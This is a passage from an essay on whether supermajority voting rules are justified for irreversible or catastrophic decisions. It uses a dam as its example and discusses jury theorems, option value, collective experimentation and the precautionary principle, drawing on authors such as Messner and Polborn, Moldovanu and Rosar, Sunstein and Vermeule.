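People usually vote on a mix of interests and judgment. When a resident votes no to save their home, or a builder votes yes for the work, the vote is not evidence about whether the dam will burst. An assembly that wants to use the jury calculation would do better to have disinterested people vote on safety first, then decide separately whether the dam is fair.

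### Everyone can be wrong together

This result depends mostly on the assumption that members judge independently. Suppose instead that all 101 members rely on one engineering report. There is a 2 percent chance that the report is misleading, in which case each member has a 60 percent chance of being wrong. A large majority in favour could then mean that the dam is safe or that the report has misled everyone. However large the majority, the odds that the dam is safe can't rise above 98 to two, or 49 to one. The assembly needs 99 to one, so it should reject the dam even after a unanimous vote in favour.

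Raising the threshold can't correct an error in evidence that all the voters rely on. A second report might reveal the error if it comes from engineers who share neither data nor employers with those who wrote the first. Separate veto holders can also make the same mistake if they all rely on the same evidence.

More agreement can even weaken the case. *Too good to be true* (2016) examines police line-ups in which witnesses pick out a suspect. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand and there is a 1 percent chance that the line-up is biased towards the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95 percent certainty. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability of guilt is highest with five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three.

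Dewan uses similar reasoning to explain why the Sanhedrin, the capital court of Talmudic law, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. In Dewan's model, an outside power may control the court, which then convicts unanimously whether or not the defendant is guilty. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that somebody similarly controls the committee of 15 and makes every member vote yes. A vote of 14 to one still gives odds of about 195 to one that the dam is safe, but a vote of 15 to none gives odds barely better than even, because 15 independent members would rarely all agree.

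That result depends on the assumption that pressure always produces complete unanimity. A manipulator who knew the rule could try to arrange a single dissent, though Dewan argues that this would take more resources. Still, some unanimous votes are poor evidence. Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, notes that votes in Communist regimes were almost unanimous because party members who opposed the official platform risked their careers. An assembly can reduce this danger with a secret ballot. The Sanhedrin had its junior judges vote first so that they would not defer to their seniors.

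### How unanimity can let a bad project through

The argument so far assumes that every member votes according to their own evidence. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that jurors may have a reason to vote against their own evidence when conviction requires a unanimous vote. A juror's vote changes the outcome only if all the others vote to convict. If they do, they presumably found the evidence convincing, so a juror with doubts may conclude that the doubts are mistaken and vote to convict as well. But the others can reason in the same way, and then their votes are weaker evidence of guilt than they appear. In this model, unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

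Requiring unanimity can make a board more likely to approve an unsafe dam, just as it can make a jury more likely to convict an innocent defendant. Suppose a safety board has 12 members who are each right 60 percent of the time, and that approving an unsafe dam is as bad as rejecting a safe one. If all members voted on their own evidence, a unanimity rule would approve only about one unsafe dam in 60,000. But members may vote strategically. In one equilibrium, where no member can gain by changing strategy alone, members whose evidence is unfavourable still vote yes 83 percent of the time. The board then approves 28 percent of unsafe dams and rejects 57 percent of safe ones. A threshold of seven votes would reduce these errors to 16 and 33 percent.

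The effect is much smaller if a false approval is far worse than a false rejection, because members with doubts then need much stronger reassurance before voting yes. In the committee of 15, with a false approval 99 times as bad, members with doubts vote yes only about 6 percent of the time, and the chance of approving an unsafe dam rises from about one in a million to four in a million. Unanimity's main fault in that case is still that it blocks more than 99.9 percent of safe dams.

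Real jurors also talk to each other, and a jury that can't agree usually causes a mistrial instead of an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds limited communication and mistrials to the model separately. It identifies conditions under which each juror does best by voting on their own evidence if the others do the same, and finds that unanimity then beats every other rule. A safety board could adopt both features by requiring members to share evidence before the vote and treating a split vote as grounds for a new review. Sharing evidence only works if the members have the same aim, since someone who profits from the dam has a reason to keep quiet about a crack.

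### When the loss has no limit

As L grows, the threshold L/(G + L) approaches 100 percent. Once a loser would lose more than 99 times what a winner gains, an assembly of 100 should approve the dam only if the vote is unanimous. A unanimous vote would still be enough, because nobody would lose.

Existential loss is different because it would also fall on the people who voted yes. Even if all 100 expect to gain, they may have misjudged the danger. Let r be the chance that the project destroys everything. Approval is worthwhile only if the expected gain, (1 − r)G, is greater than the expected loss, rL, which means r must be below G/(G + L). If L is a million times G, the risk has to be below about one in a million. If L is infinite, the risk has to be exactly zero, and no vote can establish that. In the jury calculation, even a unanimous vote of 101 gives finite odds, about 6 × 10¹⁷ to one.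 With an infinite L, the rule therefore forbids every project with any chance of causing extinction, whatever its benefits.

Nguyen reaches similar extremes by a different argument. In Buchanan and Tullock's model, the best rule can be unanimity or no collective decision at all, depending on the shape of the cost curves. But people in that model act privately when they don't decide together. Having no collective decision about a dangerous technology could therefore leave every private developer free to go ahead, which is the opposite of a ban.

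One reply is that no loss is infinitely bad. People drive to the cinema although it slightly raises their risk of dying, so they evidently don't treat their own deaths as infinitely bad. Extinction is far worse than one death, but its badness may still have a limit, and any limit allows projects whose risk is small enough. But how small the risk must be depends heavily on where the limit is. If one member thinks extinction is a million times as bad as losing the project's benefits, and another thinks it is a trillion times as bad, the first will accept a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction and the second will reject it, even if they agree on all the facts.

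Refusing a project may also risk extinction. For example, an asteroid might have a three in 1,000 chance of hitting the Earth and ending human life. A mission to deflect it would reduce that chance to one in 1,000, including the danger of pushing it the wrong way. Both choices risk the same loss, so a larger loss strengthens the case for the mission. If members disagree about which choice is riskier, and the two errors are equally bad, the jury calculation requires a lead of only one vote.

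This second reply needs evidence about the risk of refusing. Without it, anyone can say that stopping a favourite project has some tiny chance of ending humanity, and if L is large enough, even a made-up difference in risk could decide the matter. If approval is clearly more dangerous than refusal, a demanding standard is still justified, but independent evidence of safety will help more to meet it than a few extra votes from people who have all read the same report.

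## What does the chance to wait and learn add to the case for a supermajority?

Independent evidence of safety takes time to gather, and an assembly that floods the valley now can't use what it learns later. This is a reason to wait even if the dam looks worthwhile today. Economists can calculate how much waiting is worth to a single decision-maker. But a group that votes twice doesn't behave like one person who decides twice, so it is less clear whether the value of waiting also justifies a higher voting threshold.

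### What waiting is worth to one person

Suppose a single planner can build the dam now or in ten years. In the first decade it would bring a net benefit of €10 million. After that, it is equally likely to bring another €100 million or to do €60 million of harm, for example because a fishery turns out to depend on the valley. In ten years the planner will know which.

Building now is worth 10 + 50 − 30, or €30 million on average. A planner who ignores the coming news would value building in ten years at 50 − 30, or €20 million, and so would build now. But a planner who waits will build only if the news is good, so waiting is worth half of 100, or €50 million. The option value is what the planner gains by being able to act on the news, which is 50 − 20, or €30 million.

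Arrow and Fisher introduced this idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the economist Claude Henry published on it the same year. Economists often call it "quasi-option value", because "option value" already had another meaning. The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn as its three conditions. If the planner could restore the valley for free, or if no new information were coming, the planner would have no reason to wait.

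The example follows a model in Fisher and Hanemann (1985), *Quasi-Option Value*, which treats option value as a kind of tax on development. A planner who relies on today's averages should subtract €30 million from the value of building now. This may not change the decision, and Arrow and Fisher never held that irreversible projects should always be delayed. If the dam brought €40 million in its first decade instead of €10 million, building now would be worth €60 million and waiting €50 million.

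### Why groups are bad at waiting

The option to wait can't hurt a single planner, who can ignore it. But a member of an assembly who votes to wait leaves the later decision to everybody else.

Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, studied what follows from this. In their main case, an odd number of people vote on a project that lasts two periods. In each period, every member has an even chance of gaining or losing from the project, independently of the other members and of the previous period. Members learn how the project affects them in each period only when that period begins. If they reject it in the first period, they vote again in the second under the same threshold. A winner gains 1 − c per period and a loser loses c, where c is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

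Simple majority would be the best rule if the first vote were final, but with a second vote the best threshold lies between 7/11 and 2/3, or about 63.6 to 66.7 percent. The following example shows why, using 101 members and two projects, with payoffs multiplied by 100.

| | Good project | Bad project |
|---|---|---|
| Each winner gains, each loser loses (per period) | 80, 20 | 20, 80 |
| Whose vote depends on the rule | Today's losers | Today's winners |
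| Approving now is worth, to them | +10 | −10 |
| Waiting is worth, under simple majority | +17 | −13 |
| So they vote | No | Yes |
| Waiting is worth, under a two-thirds rule | About 0 | About 0 |
| So they vote | Yes | No |

If the good project is approved today, someone who starts as a loser would lose 20 now and gain 30 on average later, an average net gain of 10. They vote against it because, under simple majority, it has a fair chance of passing next time, when they may be a winner. With the bad project, today's winners would gain 20 now and lose 30 on average later. They still approve it, because a later majority may impose it when they are losers, and approving it now at least gets them the 20.

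A two-thirds rule makes it very unlikely that anything will pass in the second period. Members then have little to hope for or fear from waiting, so all 101 approve the good project and reject the bad one. But the rule also blocks middling projects that only a narrow majority supports, which is why the best threshold isn't even higher. Simple majority is the worst of all the rules compared, behind even unanimity.

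The exact range depends on the assumption that every value of c is equally likely. If c were always one quarter, so that winners gained three times what losers lost, simple majority would still be the best rule.

### Better off without the choice

In the same model, however, a society with more than five voters does worse on average if it can wait than if it must decide once and for all by simple majority, even if it picks the best threshold for waiting. The high threshold leads voters to vote honestly on the good and bad projects, but it blocks many of the middling ones. With the best threshold, this loss almost disappears in a very large electorate. If that electorate keeps simple majority, waiting cuts the average benefit by about 44 percent, according to Messner and Polborn's formulas.

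Using a different threshold for each vote solves the problem. The best combination is close to a simple majority in the first vote and at least 7/11 in the second. This makes it harder to use the model to defend a supermajority for the first vote, because the high threshold helps by limiting what members can expect from the second. Messner and Polborn think such a scheme would rarely be practical, since people would argue about whether a proposal was new or an old one under another name.

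Their result also doesn't depend much on irreversibility. If members can cancel a project in the second period, by the same threshold that approved it, the best threshold stays between 7/11 and three quarters, and rises slightly as cancelling becomes easier. Under a supermajority rule, the second vote will probably change nothing, so members choose in the first period as if their decision were permanent. This is a reason to use supermajorities for decisions whose effects on each voter are hard to predict, whether or not those decisions can be undone.

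### LEAVE, REMAIN and a threshold that depends on the future

Moldovanu and Rosar (2021), in *Brexit*, connect the threshold to irreversibility more directly. In their model, a very large electorate votes each period between LEAVE, which is final, and REMAIN, which allows another vote. They mention building a dam as another application, with LEAVE standing for construction. REMAIN gives everyone a payoff of ½ per period, while LEAVE gives 1 to the people it currently benefits and 0 to the rest. The share of people who benefit from LEAVE changes randomly between periods.

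If LEAVE were reversible, a planner who wanted the highest average payoff would simply follow the majority each time. Since it isn't, the planner should leave only if today's average gain is at least as large as the option value of remaining. The cutoff p*, the share of winners at which the two are equal, satisfies

p* − ½ = δ × E[max(0, p* − p)]

Here p is next period's share of winners, E averages over its possible values, and δ is the weight on the next period relative to this one. The right-hand side is the planner's gain from still being able to remain if support turns out to be low.

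In the neutral, uniform case, every share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. The average on the right of Moldovanu and Rosar's equation is then p*²/2, so the equation becomes δp*² − 2p* + 1 = 0. Its solution is p* = 1/(1 + √(1 − δ)).

| Weight on the next period (δ) | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 69% |
| 0.9 | 76% |
| 0.99 | 91% |

Individual votes don't reflect the option value of waiting. When δ is 0.8, that value is 0.19, but each winner gains 0.5 by leaving now, so all the winners vote LEAVE and all the losers vote REMAIN. Because the result shows only who gains today, the threshold has to account for the option value.

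These percentages are less precise than they look, because they depend on how quickly people's interests change, which a constitution's drafters would have to guess. For someone who discounts the future by 1 percent a year, δ is 0.99 if interests change every year, which gives a threshold of 91 percent. If they change every ten years, δ is about 0.90 and the threshold is 76 percent.

### Approving early because others will

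The outcome can be much worse when LEAVE is usually bad for most people. In one of Moldovanu and Rosar's examples, LEAVE benefits an average of 43 percent of people in any period, and δ is 0.9. Remaining forever is then worth 0.64 more than leaving, to both winners and losers. That exceeds the 0.5 that a winner would gain today, so everybody, including today's winners, would be better off if the electorate never left.

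Voters may still choose LEAVE under simple majority. If today's winners expect the next majority of winners to choose LEAVE, remaining only postpones the loss. The advantage of remaining then falls to about 0.31, less than the 0.5 they can get now by leaving, so they vote LEAVE. Future winners can reason the same way and fulfill that expectation. Never leaving is also an equilibrium, because winners who expect others to remain will vote to remain too. The outcome depends on how voters expect each other to vote.

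A high enough threshold, above about 78 percent in this example, removes the bad equilibrium. If LEAVE needs a very large share of winners, it will probably take a long time to pass, so remaining is worth more. A lower supermajority still helps by making a hasty exit less likely.

Moldovanu and Rosar conclude that a threshold that is too low can do far more harm than one that is too high. In the example, the bad equilibrium under simple majority leaves each person worse off by about 0.37 on average when δ is 0.9 and by about 6.8 when it is 0.99, and the loss grows without limit as δ approaches 1. A loss of 1 is the difference between winning and losing from LEAVE for one period. Where LEAVE is usually good, the loss from too high a threshold ends up below 1 even as δ approaches 1. Once people expect a long wait for something that will probably benefit them, some who would lose from it today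 start voting for it too.

That last step is the weakest part of the argument. It works because everyone in the model has the same prospects, so today's losers expect to win soon. The people of the valley don't expect this, so they would keep voting no.

### When both sides can win for good

The asymmetry disappears if REMAIN can become permanent too. Under two-sided supermajority voting, the process ends as soon as either option reaches the threshold. If neither does, there is another vote in the next period. Moldovanu and Rosar took the idea partly from Nigel Farage, a leading campaigner for Brexit, who said before the 2016 referendum that a 52 to 48 defeat would be "unfinished business" but that a defeat by two thirds to one third would end it.

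This undermines the expectation behind the bad equilibrium. A winner who votes to remain may now be helping to keep the electorate in for good, because in some later period most people will be losers and REMAIN could win by a wide margin. If the future matters enough, today's winners prefer that chance to leaving. In the example, this is guaranteed once δ is above about 0.92, whatever the threshold. If leaving is sometimes right, the best threshold for LEAVE is still p*, but setting it wrong no longer risks the very large losses on one side.

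The symmetric rule for the dam in the 100-member assembly had the same form, and its drawback was that a vote of 60 to 40 settled nothing. Here that is useful, because an unsettled question leads to another vote. But the rule requires a promise that REMAIN is final, which a later assembly might not keep. In an earlier version of the paper, *Brexit Dynamic Voting with an Irreversible Option*, Moldovanu and Rosar found that requiring LEAVE to win in two consecutive periods also avoids the bad outcome without a precisely chosen threshold, which adds to the case for a second vote.

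### If waiting is dangerous, or nobody's interests change

In both voting models, nothing bad can happen during the wait. Suppose instead that there is a 10 percent chance of a flood in the first decade that would do €300 million of damage without the dam. This adds €30 million to the planner's first-decade benefit from building now, raising it from €10 million to €40 million, and with that figure it was better to build at once. Anyone who invokes option value against a project must also count the expected damage from not having it during the wait.

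The models also assume that information arrives whether or not the project goes ahead. Fisher and Hanemann think this is usually right for environmental costs. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of a valley's plants without flooding it, although someone has to pay for the research. If an assembly postpones the dam but funds no research, it won't learn about these costs by waiting. Learning about economic benefits can require some development. For example, somebody has to drill off California's coast to find out whether the rock there holds oil in commercial quantities, which is an argument for some development rather than none.

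The third assumption is that interests shift. Messner and Polborn contrast joining the euro, where voters can't tell how they will be affected, with job quotas, whose beneficiaries will favour them this year and next. In their model, the more each person's interests persist, the closer the best threshold comes to a simple majority, which it reaches when preferences are fixed. Moldovanu and Rosar agree about fixed preferences. But they find that if today's winners are likely, though not certain, to win again, and the total number of winners still fluctuates, winners become more eager to leave, so a supermajority matters more.

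The people of the valley know that they will lose their homes, and ten years of waiting won't change that, so their case for a higher threshold has to rest on the size of their loss. Waiting helps with what nobody knows yet, such as whether the rock under the dam is sound, but the chance to learn this doesn't by itself mean the assembly needs a supermajority. If all the members would gain from a safe dam and suffer from an unsafe one, and they agree about the odds, they will vote to wait whenever the planner would, under any threshold. In the voting models, supermajorities help because members with conflicting interests misuse the chance to wait.

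### When only trying teaches

People can learn the effects of some reforms only by trying them. Strulovici (2010), in *Learning While Voting*, shows that groups tend to try such reforms too little. In one of the paper's examples, a community shares its earnings equally and considers letting everyone keep their own. Nobody knows who has a talent for finding profitable work. If the community tries the reform, talented people gradually discover their talent, while the others increasingly doubt that they have it.

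Each member faces two risks that someone deciding alone would not. Talented members may become a majority and make the change permanent, trapping the rest, which Strulovici calls the loser trap. Or doubtful members may vote to reverse the change just as somebody discovers a talent, which is called winner frustration.

Suppose that 50 of 101 members already know they are winners, that winners earn three times the safe income, and that losers earn nothing. One more winner would give the winners a majority. The other 51 will end the trial unless each of them has at least a 32 percent chance of being a winner, however quickly the trial would produce results. If results came almost at once, a person deciding alone would continue at nearly any odds, because they would give up almost no income to find out.

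A supermajority doesn't solve this problem in general. If the reform needs unanimity to continue, nobody can be trapped in it, but winners can hardly expect to keep it either, so there is less reason to start. Strulovici proves that no fixed threshold is best in all cases. In the main version of the model, a threshold that rises on a schedule agreed in advance does work. It starts low so that the trial can begin, and rises because a good reform should have produced more winners by then. This suits a trial that the community can stop, such as a small test dam on a side stream, but it can't help with a step that is irreversible from the first day.

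A group may refuse to start a project even if its members could abandon it later. In Garlappi, Giammarino and Lazrak (2019), *Belief Polarization and Investment*, an optimist and a pessimist must agree both to begin a project and to abandon it. Each would begin the project if they alone could decide when to abandon it. But the pessimist expects the optimist to hold on too long, and refuses to begin if their beliefs are far enough apart.

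Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2019), in *Collective Experimentation*, tested a simple version of Strulovici's theory on 96 students, who played 15 rounds in groups of three. A safe project paid each player 350 tokens. A risky one paid 500 to winners and 50 to losers, and each player had an even chance of being either. After each of two stages, a winner had a 50 percent chance of finding out that they were one. Half the students voted by simple majority before, between and after these stages. The others voted only before and after. In theory the second rule is better, because with a middle vote, two players who saw that the third was a winner would stop the trial too early.

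In practice they stopped it in only a third of such cases, and the rule without the middle vote, which was better in theory, did worse. Compared with choosing the safe project, groups lost an average of 14.4 tokens without the middle vote and 3.0 with it. Players who had received no good news often voted for the risky project anyway, and the middle vote gave the group another chance to drop it. The middle vote also led groups to reject some good projects. With it, they adopted 75 percent of the projects that had revealed at least two winners, compared with 94 percent without it. But they also adopted fewer of the projects that had revealed only one, 22 percent compared with 36 percent.

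The experiment shows that a rule designed for voters who reason correctly can do worse than a cruder one when voters are too hopeful. The cruder rule did better here because it let them vote again before the final decision. The experiment used groups of three students playing for $10 to $40, so it is weak evidence about parliaments.

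## Does the precautionary principle support a special voting rule?

The voting models need estimates of gains, losses and how quickly interests change, and these may not exist for a new technology. Lawyers and environmentalists developed the precautionary principle for such cases. Roughly, the principle is that people should guard against serious harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. If the principle is right, it might supply the extra premise that the argument for a supermajority rule needs.

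### Several principles under one name

German environmental policy used a forerunner of the precautionary principle in the mid-1970s, according to Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), and at least 14 international documents have since included some version of it. Vermeule's *The Constitution of Risk* (2014) cites a count of 19 versions in its chapter *Precautionary Constitutionalism*.

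The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. The Wingspread Statement, issued in 1998 by scientists, officials, lawyers and activists, goes further and shifts the burden of proof. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes one principle for irreversible harm and another for catastrophe. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, and limits it to cases that meet four conditions. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) sets out these conditions. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, base their argument on the risk of ruin, a loss from which nobody can recover.

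| Version | What triggers it | What it requires | What evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, Principle 15 | A threat of serious or irreversible damage | Governments may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty to postpone cost-effective measures | Some sign of a threat; the text sets no standard |
| Wingspread | A threat of any harm to health or the environment | Precautionary measures, and proof from whoever proposes the activity | Some causal links may remain unproven |
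| Sunstein, irreversible harm | Irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood | Paying to keep open the option of preventing it later | Little, since missing information is part of the trigger |
| Sunstein, catastrophic harm | A possible catastrophe | Special precautions against the worst case | Enough to show that a catastrophe is possible |
| Gardiner | Nobody knows the probabilities, and every alternative to the precaution may end in catastrophe | Taking the precaution | Assurance that the precaution will prevent catastrophe at minimal cost |
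| Taleb and colleagues | Possible ruin that spreads through a whole system | No action without near-certainty that it is safe | Analysis of whether harm could spread, without an estimate of its probability |

Principle 15 rules out only one reason for inaction, the lack of full scientific certainty. A government can still refuse to act because a measure costs too much or because it lacks the means. Under Rio, a minister may stop the dam without proof of harm, whereas under Wingspread the river agency may not build until it has met the burden of proof. Most versions of the precautionary principle don't specify how likely the harm must be. Hopster, writing on decisions under climate uncertainty, finds scholars agreed that it must be a realistic possibility and not a far-fetched fantasy, though they still have to decide which harms count as realistic.

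Maximin ranks options only by their worst possible results. Suppose a dam will bring either a benefit of €100 million or a loss of €60 million, nobody knows which is likelier, and refusing it brings neither gain nor loss. The worst result of building is a loss of €60 million and the worst result of refusing is zero, so maximin rejects the dam. Some writers have linked precaution to a different rule, minimax regret, which picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best available result. Refusing could forgo €100 million, while building could turn out €60 million worse than refusing, so minimax regret approves the dam. Steel points out that a useful precautionary principle can't be identical to both rules.

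Gardiner restricts maximin to cases where a precaution would sacrifice little and be sure to prevent a catastrophe. Steel replies that many other rules give the same answer in such easy cases, so these cases don't show which rule to follow in hard ones. The dam is a hard case because refusing it could leave the towns downstream much worse off and wouldn't guarantee that a catastrophe is avoided. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects that a handful of practices from navigation match our intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does.

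### The argument from ruin

Taleb and colleagues borrow their argument from the mathematics of gambling. Someone who keeps accepting the same small chance of losing everything will eventually lose everything. If the risk is one in 10,000 each time, the chance of ruin is almost 10 percent after 1,000 rounds and 63 percent after 10,000. They conclude that society must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable. They also count a harm that lasts forever as infinite. The drawback of treating any loss as infinite is that no benefit could then justify even the slightest risk of it.

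The gambling argument is the better of the two, but it applies only to a series of risks. Even an endless series can be fairly safe if the risks shrink. If the first project has a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin and each later project has half the chance of the one before, the total risk never exceeds two in 10,000. The argument still matters for voting rules, because a rule applies to every project that comes up. If an assembly approves one project a year, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin, the total risk over a thousand years is almost 10 percent, even though each project looks acceptable by itself.

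Taleb and colleagues apply their principle narrowly. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can cross with wild plants and spread. They would leave small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the harm from an accident would stay local. The dam doesn't qualify by that test either, even though the fish would be gone for good. Gelman (2015) agrees that global risks deserve different treatment, but doesn't think this settles the policy on modified crops. He also recalls Jon Baron's charge that the precautionary principle is an example of omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than harm from not acting.

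### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein's main objection is that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance. It forbids building the dam, because that may wipe out the fish, but also forbids refusing to build it, because people may drown. It also forbids any smaller dam that carries some of both risks. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they see only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. They also neglect probabilities, trust nature too much and miss the side effects of regulation.

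Taleb and colleagues say their version of the precautionary principle wouldn't rule out crossing the road, because one pedestrian's death doesn't spread to everybody else. The principle works when only one of the options risks ruin. When both do, they are wary of adding a new intervention to prevent harm and would rather remove the cause of the danger. But nobody can remove an asteroid's orbit, so their warning, taken strictly, would count against a mission to deflect one even if the mission made extinction less likely.

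Steel's reply is more general. A version of the principle can't justify a precaution if that same version also counts against it. The version "ban anything that might cause irreversible harm" rules out the dam, but it also rules out banning the dam, because people may drown if the assembly does so. It therefore can't justify the ban. A more moderate version requires some scientific evidence of irreversible harm, and then recommends a substitute if one is feasible. It might support flood walls around the towns, provided there is no similar evidence against the walls. If several precautions pass this test, Steel prefers the least costly. Steel also rejects versions that require so much evidence that uncertainty becomes a reason for endless delay.

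This keeps the principle from contradicting itself, but it also means that the principle will sometimes give no guidance. If there is good evidence that every option, including the flood walls, could do irreversible harm, the assembly has to compare the harms.

### From what to choose to who must agree

All these principles concern what to choose, not how many people have to agree. An official deciding alone could follow any of them, and requiring unanimity wouldn't stop an assembly from violating them all. Steel notes that people can read the precautionary principle as a constraint on how to make decisions, as a rule for choosing policies or as a standard of evidence. Even the first reading restricts only the reasoning behind a decision, for example by ruling out uncertainty as a ground for inaction.

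A high threshold can work against precaution. Banning a dangerous chemical may take a new law, and if laws need 67 votes out of 100, then 34 members can keep the chemical on sale. Sunstein (2006) warns in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* that politicians may delay precautions without good reason when the costs come now and the benefits come much later. A supermajority requirement for new precautions would make that delay easier. So the argument from precaution can support a higher threshold only for approving hazards.

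Steel's test applies here too. If approving a dam should need 67 votes because the dam may do irreversible harm, and refusing it may also do irreversible harm, then refusing it should need 67 votes as well. This is the symmetric rule again. In a 60 to 40 vote neither side would have enough votes, so the voting rule would have the same paralysis that Sunstein found in the precautionary principle.

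### Votes as a burden of proof

The burden of proof is the most natural link between precaution and a supermajority. If the river agency must show that its dam is safe, the law could require it to convince 67 members instead of 51. Criminal law also uses a high burden of proof as a precaution, but that burden doesn't require a vote. Vermeule describes the reasonable-doubt rule as a precaution against convicting the innocent, and reports that courts and commentators have been willing to acquit ten guilty people, or even 100 or more, to spare one innocent person. The rule is a standard for weighing evidence, and a judge sitting alone can apply it.

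A standard of evidence places the burden on the agency more directly than a voting rule does. Vermeule's examples of precaution include stringent tests for new drugs before companies can sell them, and for the design of nuclear power plants. An assembly could likewise refuse to vote on the dam until two teams of engineers, working from separate data, had examined the rock beneath it. This requirement would stop 67 members from approving the dam based on a single misleading report, which a two-thirds rule would allow.

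Somebody still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, and a majority that badly wants the dam may decide that it is. A supermajority rule could help here. The law might let 51 members approve a dam that has passed independent review, but require 67 to approve one that hasn't. Outsiders would have to appoint the reviewers, because otherwise the majority could choose friendly ones.

Taleb and colleagues' demand for near-certainty suggests another argument for a special voting rule. If well-informed people were nearly certain that the dam was safe, few of them would vote against it, so a large dissent is a sign that they are not. This argument is reasonable for a panel of engineers but much weaker for an assembly, because its members also vote according to their interests.

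### Protecting whoever would lose most

Maximin resembles a concern for the person who would end up worst off. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* groups the precautionary principle with the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which gives priority to the worst-off. It distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. The first is that when we can't assign sharp probabilities, we should decide as if they were unfavourable. The second is that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when we know the odds. Research that supplies the missing probabilities can weaken the first reason but not the second.

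A supermajority rule protects the people who would lose most from the dam only if enough members oppose building it. Compulsory insurance would protect them more reliably. Before building, the agency would have to buy a policy or pay into a fund, and anyone who lost a home or a business could claim. The premium would also make the agency consider losses it might otherwise ignore. But insurance can't replace a species, and claims could exceed what the insurer is able to pay.

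Constitutional lawyers have faced a similar choice between prevention and compensation. In *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, the next chapter of the book, Vermeule recounts how Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes opposed a precautionary limit on state taxes that might burden the federal government. Holmes wrote that the power to tax is not the power to destroy "while this Court sits". He thought judges could deal with abuses as they arose.

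That works only if the court survives the abuse. In a story from Plutarch that Vermeule retells, the Roman consul Publicola let anyone kill a would-be tyrant without trial, as long as the killer produced proof of the crime, because a successful tyrant would be too powerful to try. An existential loss would leave no court, no insurer and nobody to make a claim, so protection has to come beforehand. This is a good argument for precaution, but it leaves open whether the precaution should be a voting threshold or a standard of evidence.

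### Overconfident majorities

A third argument for a supermajority is that majorities underestimate disasters. Sunstein favors special precautions against catastrophe partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses.

Such a bias would raise the threshold in the jury calculation. When the 101 members were equally good at recognising safe and unsafe dams, the assembly needed 57 yes votes. Suppose the stakes are the same but the members are optimists, who each vote yes 70 percent of the time if the dam is safe and 50 percent of the time if it isn't. A yes vote is then weaker evidence of safety and the assembly needs 67 of them, so optimism of this kind can justify a rule very close to two-thirds.

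Fear has the opposite effect. If the members vote yes only 50 percent of the time when the dam is safe and 30 percent of the time when it isn't, 46 yes votes are enough, which is less than half. Vermeule also argues, without numbers, that biases can push people towards recklessness or towards caution, so nobody can defend a precaution by listing only the biases on one side. Several of the biases that Sunstein blames for the appeal of precaution push people towards fear. The drafters of a constitution would need to know which way members tend to err about dams, and by how much, before they could choose a voting threshold on these grounds.

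Staged approval can correct overconfidence without that knowledge. The assembly could allow a small dam on a side stream, study it for some years and then vote on the large one. Taleb and colleagues favour this kind of progress, in which mistakes stay local and people learn from them. But some dangers appear only at full size, and even a long run of successes is weak evidence against a rare disaster. A design with a 1 percent chance of failing in each use has a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 uses without a failure.

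### Constitutional precautions have risks too

In *The Constitution of Risk*, Vermeule argues that the objection to strong precaution in regulation also applies to constitutions. People may ignore a constitutional precaution when it matters. Alexander Hamilton argued that governments would ignore a ban on peacetime armies in an emergency, since insurrections had already forced Pennsylvania and Massachusetts to raise troops. A precaution may also do more harm than it prevents, or increase the danger its designers feared.

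Vermeule's best example of that last problem is a supermajority rule. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, who fears a presidential or military coup in the United States, has proposed requiring Congress to approve a president's emergency powers by larger and larger supermajorities over time. Vermeule objects that members would grant the powers more readily at first, knowing that the next vote would be harder to win. The rising threshold in Strulovici's model also made it easier to begin a trial, but that was an advantage because the community could stop the trial, whereas a president who uses the first grant of powers to seize control will not need a second vote.

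High thresholds can also shift decisions to someone who can act without a vote. When appointments still took 60 votes in the US Senate, a minority could keep an important office empty. Vermeule blames this for the conflict over presidents who filled such posts on their own while the Senate was in recess. Similarly, if an assembly can't get 67 votes for flood protection, a governor might build a dam under emergency powers, with less scrutiny than the assembly would have given it under a simple-majority rule.

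Vermeule suggests that checks against dictatorship can block reform for so long that the public welcomes a dictator who will remove them. The evidence, much of it from Latin America, is disputed. Presidential systems there may have collapsed more often only because unstable countries were more likely to adopt them. But people who want precautions against a remote risk of dictatorship can't dismiss this risk for being remote. If dictatorship could result with or without the precaution, we can't use maximin to decide whether to take it.

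Vermeule would instead weigh the risks on every side and keep a precaution only if it still seems worthwhile. *The Constitution of Risk* concedes that this may sound banal, but defends it as a way to filter out arguments that mention only one kind of risk. *A Fox in the Hedges*, a review of the book, remarks that its one big idea is to avoid having one. A more serious difficulty is that nobody can weigh risks they can't estimate, which is why people turned to precaution.

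But even rough weighing can help an assembly compare voting rules. If every dam needs 67 votes, a minority can leave the towns without protection, no matter how strong the evidence that the dam is safe. A majority can get its dam by paying for a review and waiting for the result if the 67-vote rule applies only to unreviewed dams. This second rule does less harm when the dam is safe, though people could still drown during the review.

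## Who should hold a veto over an irreversible risk?

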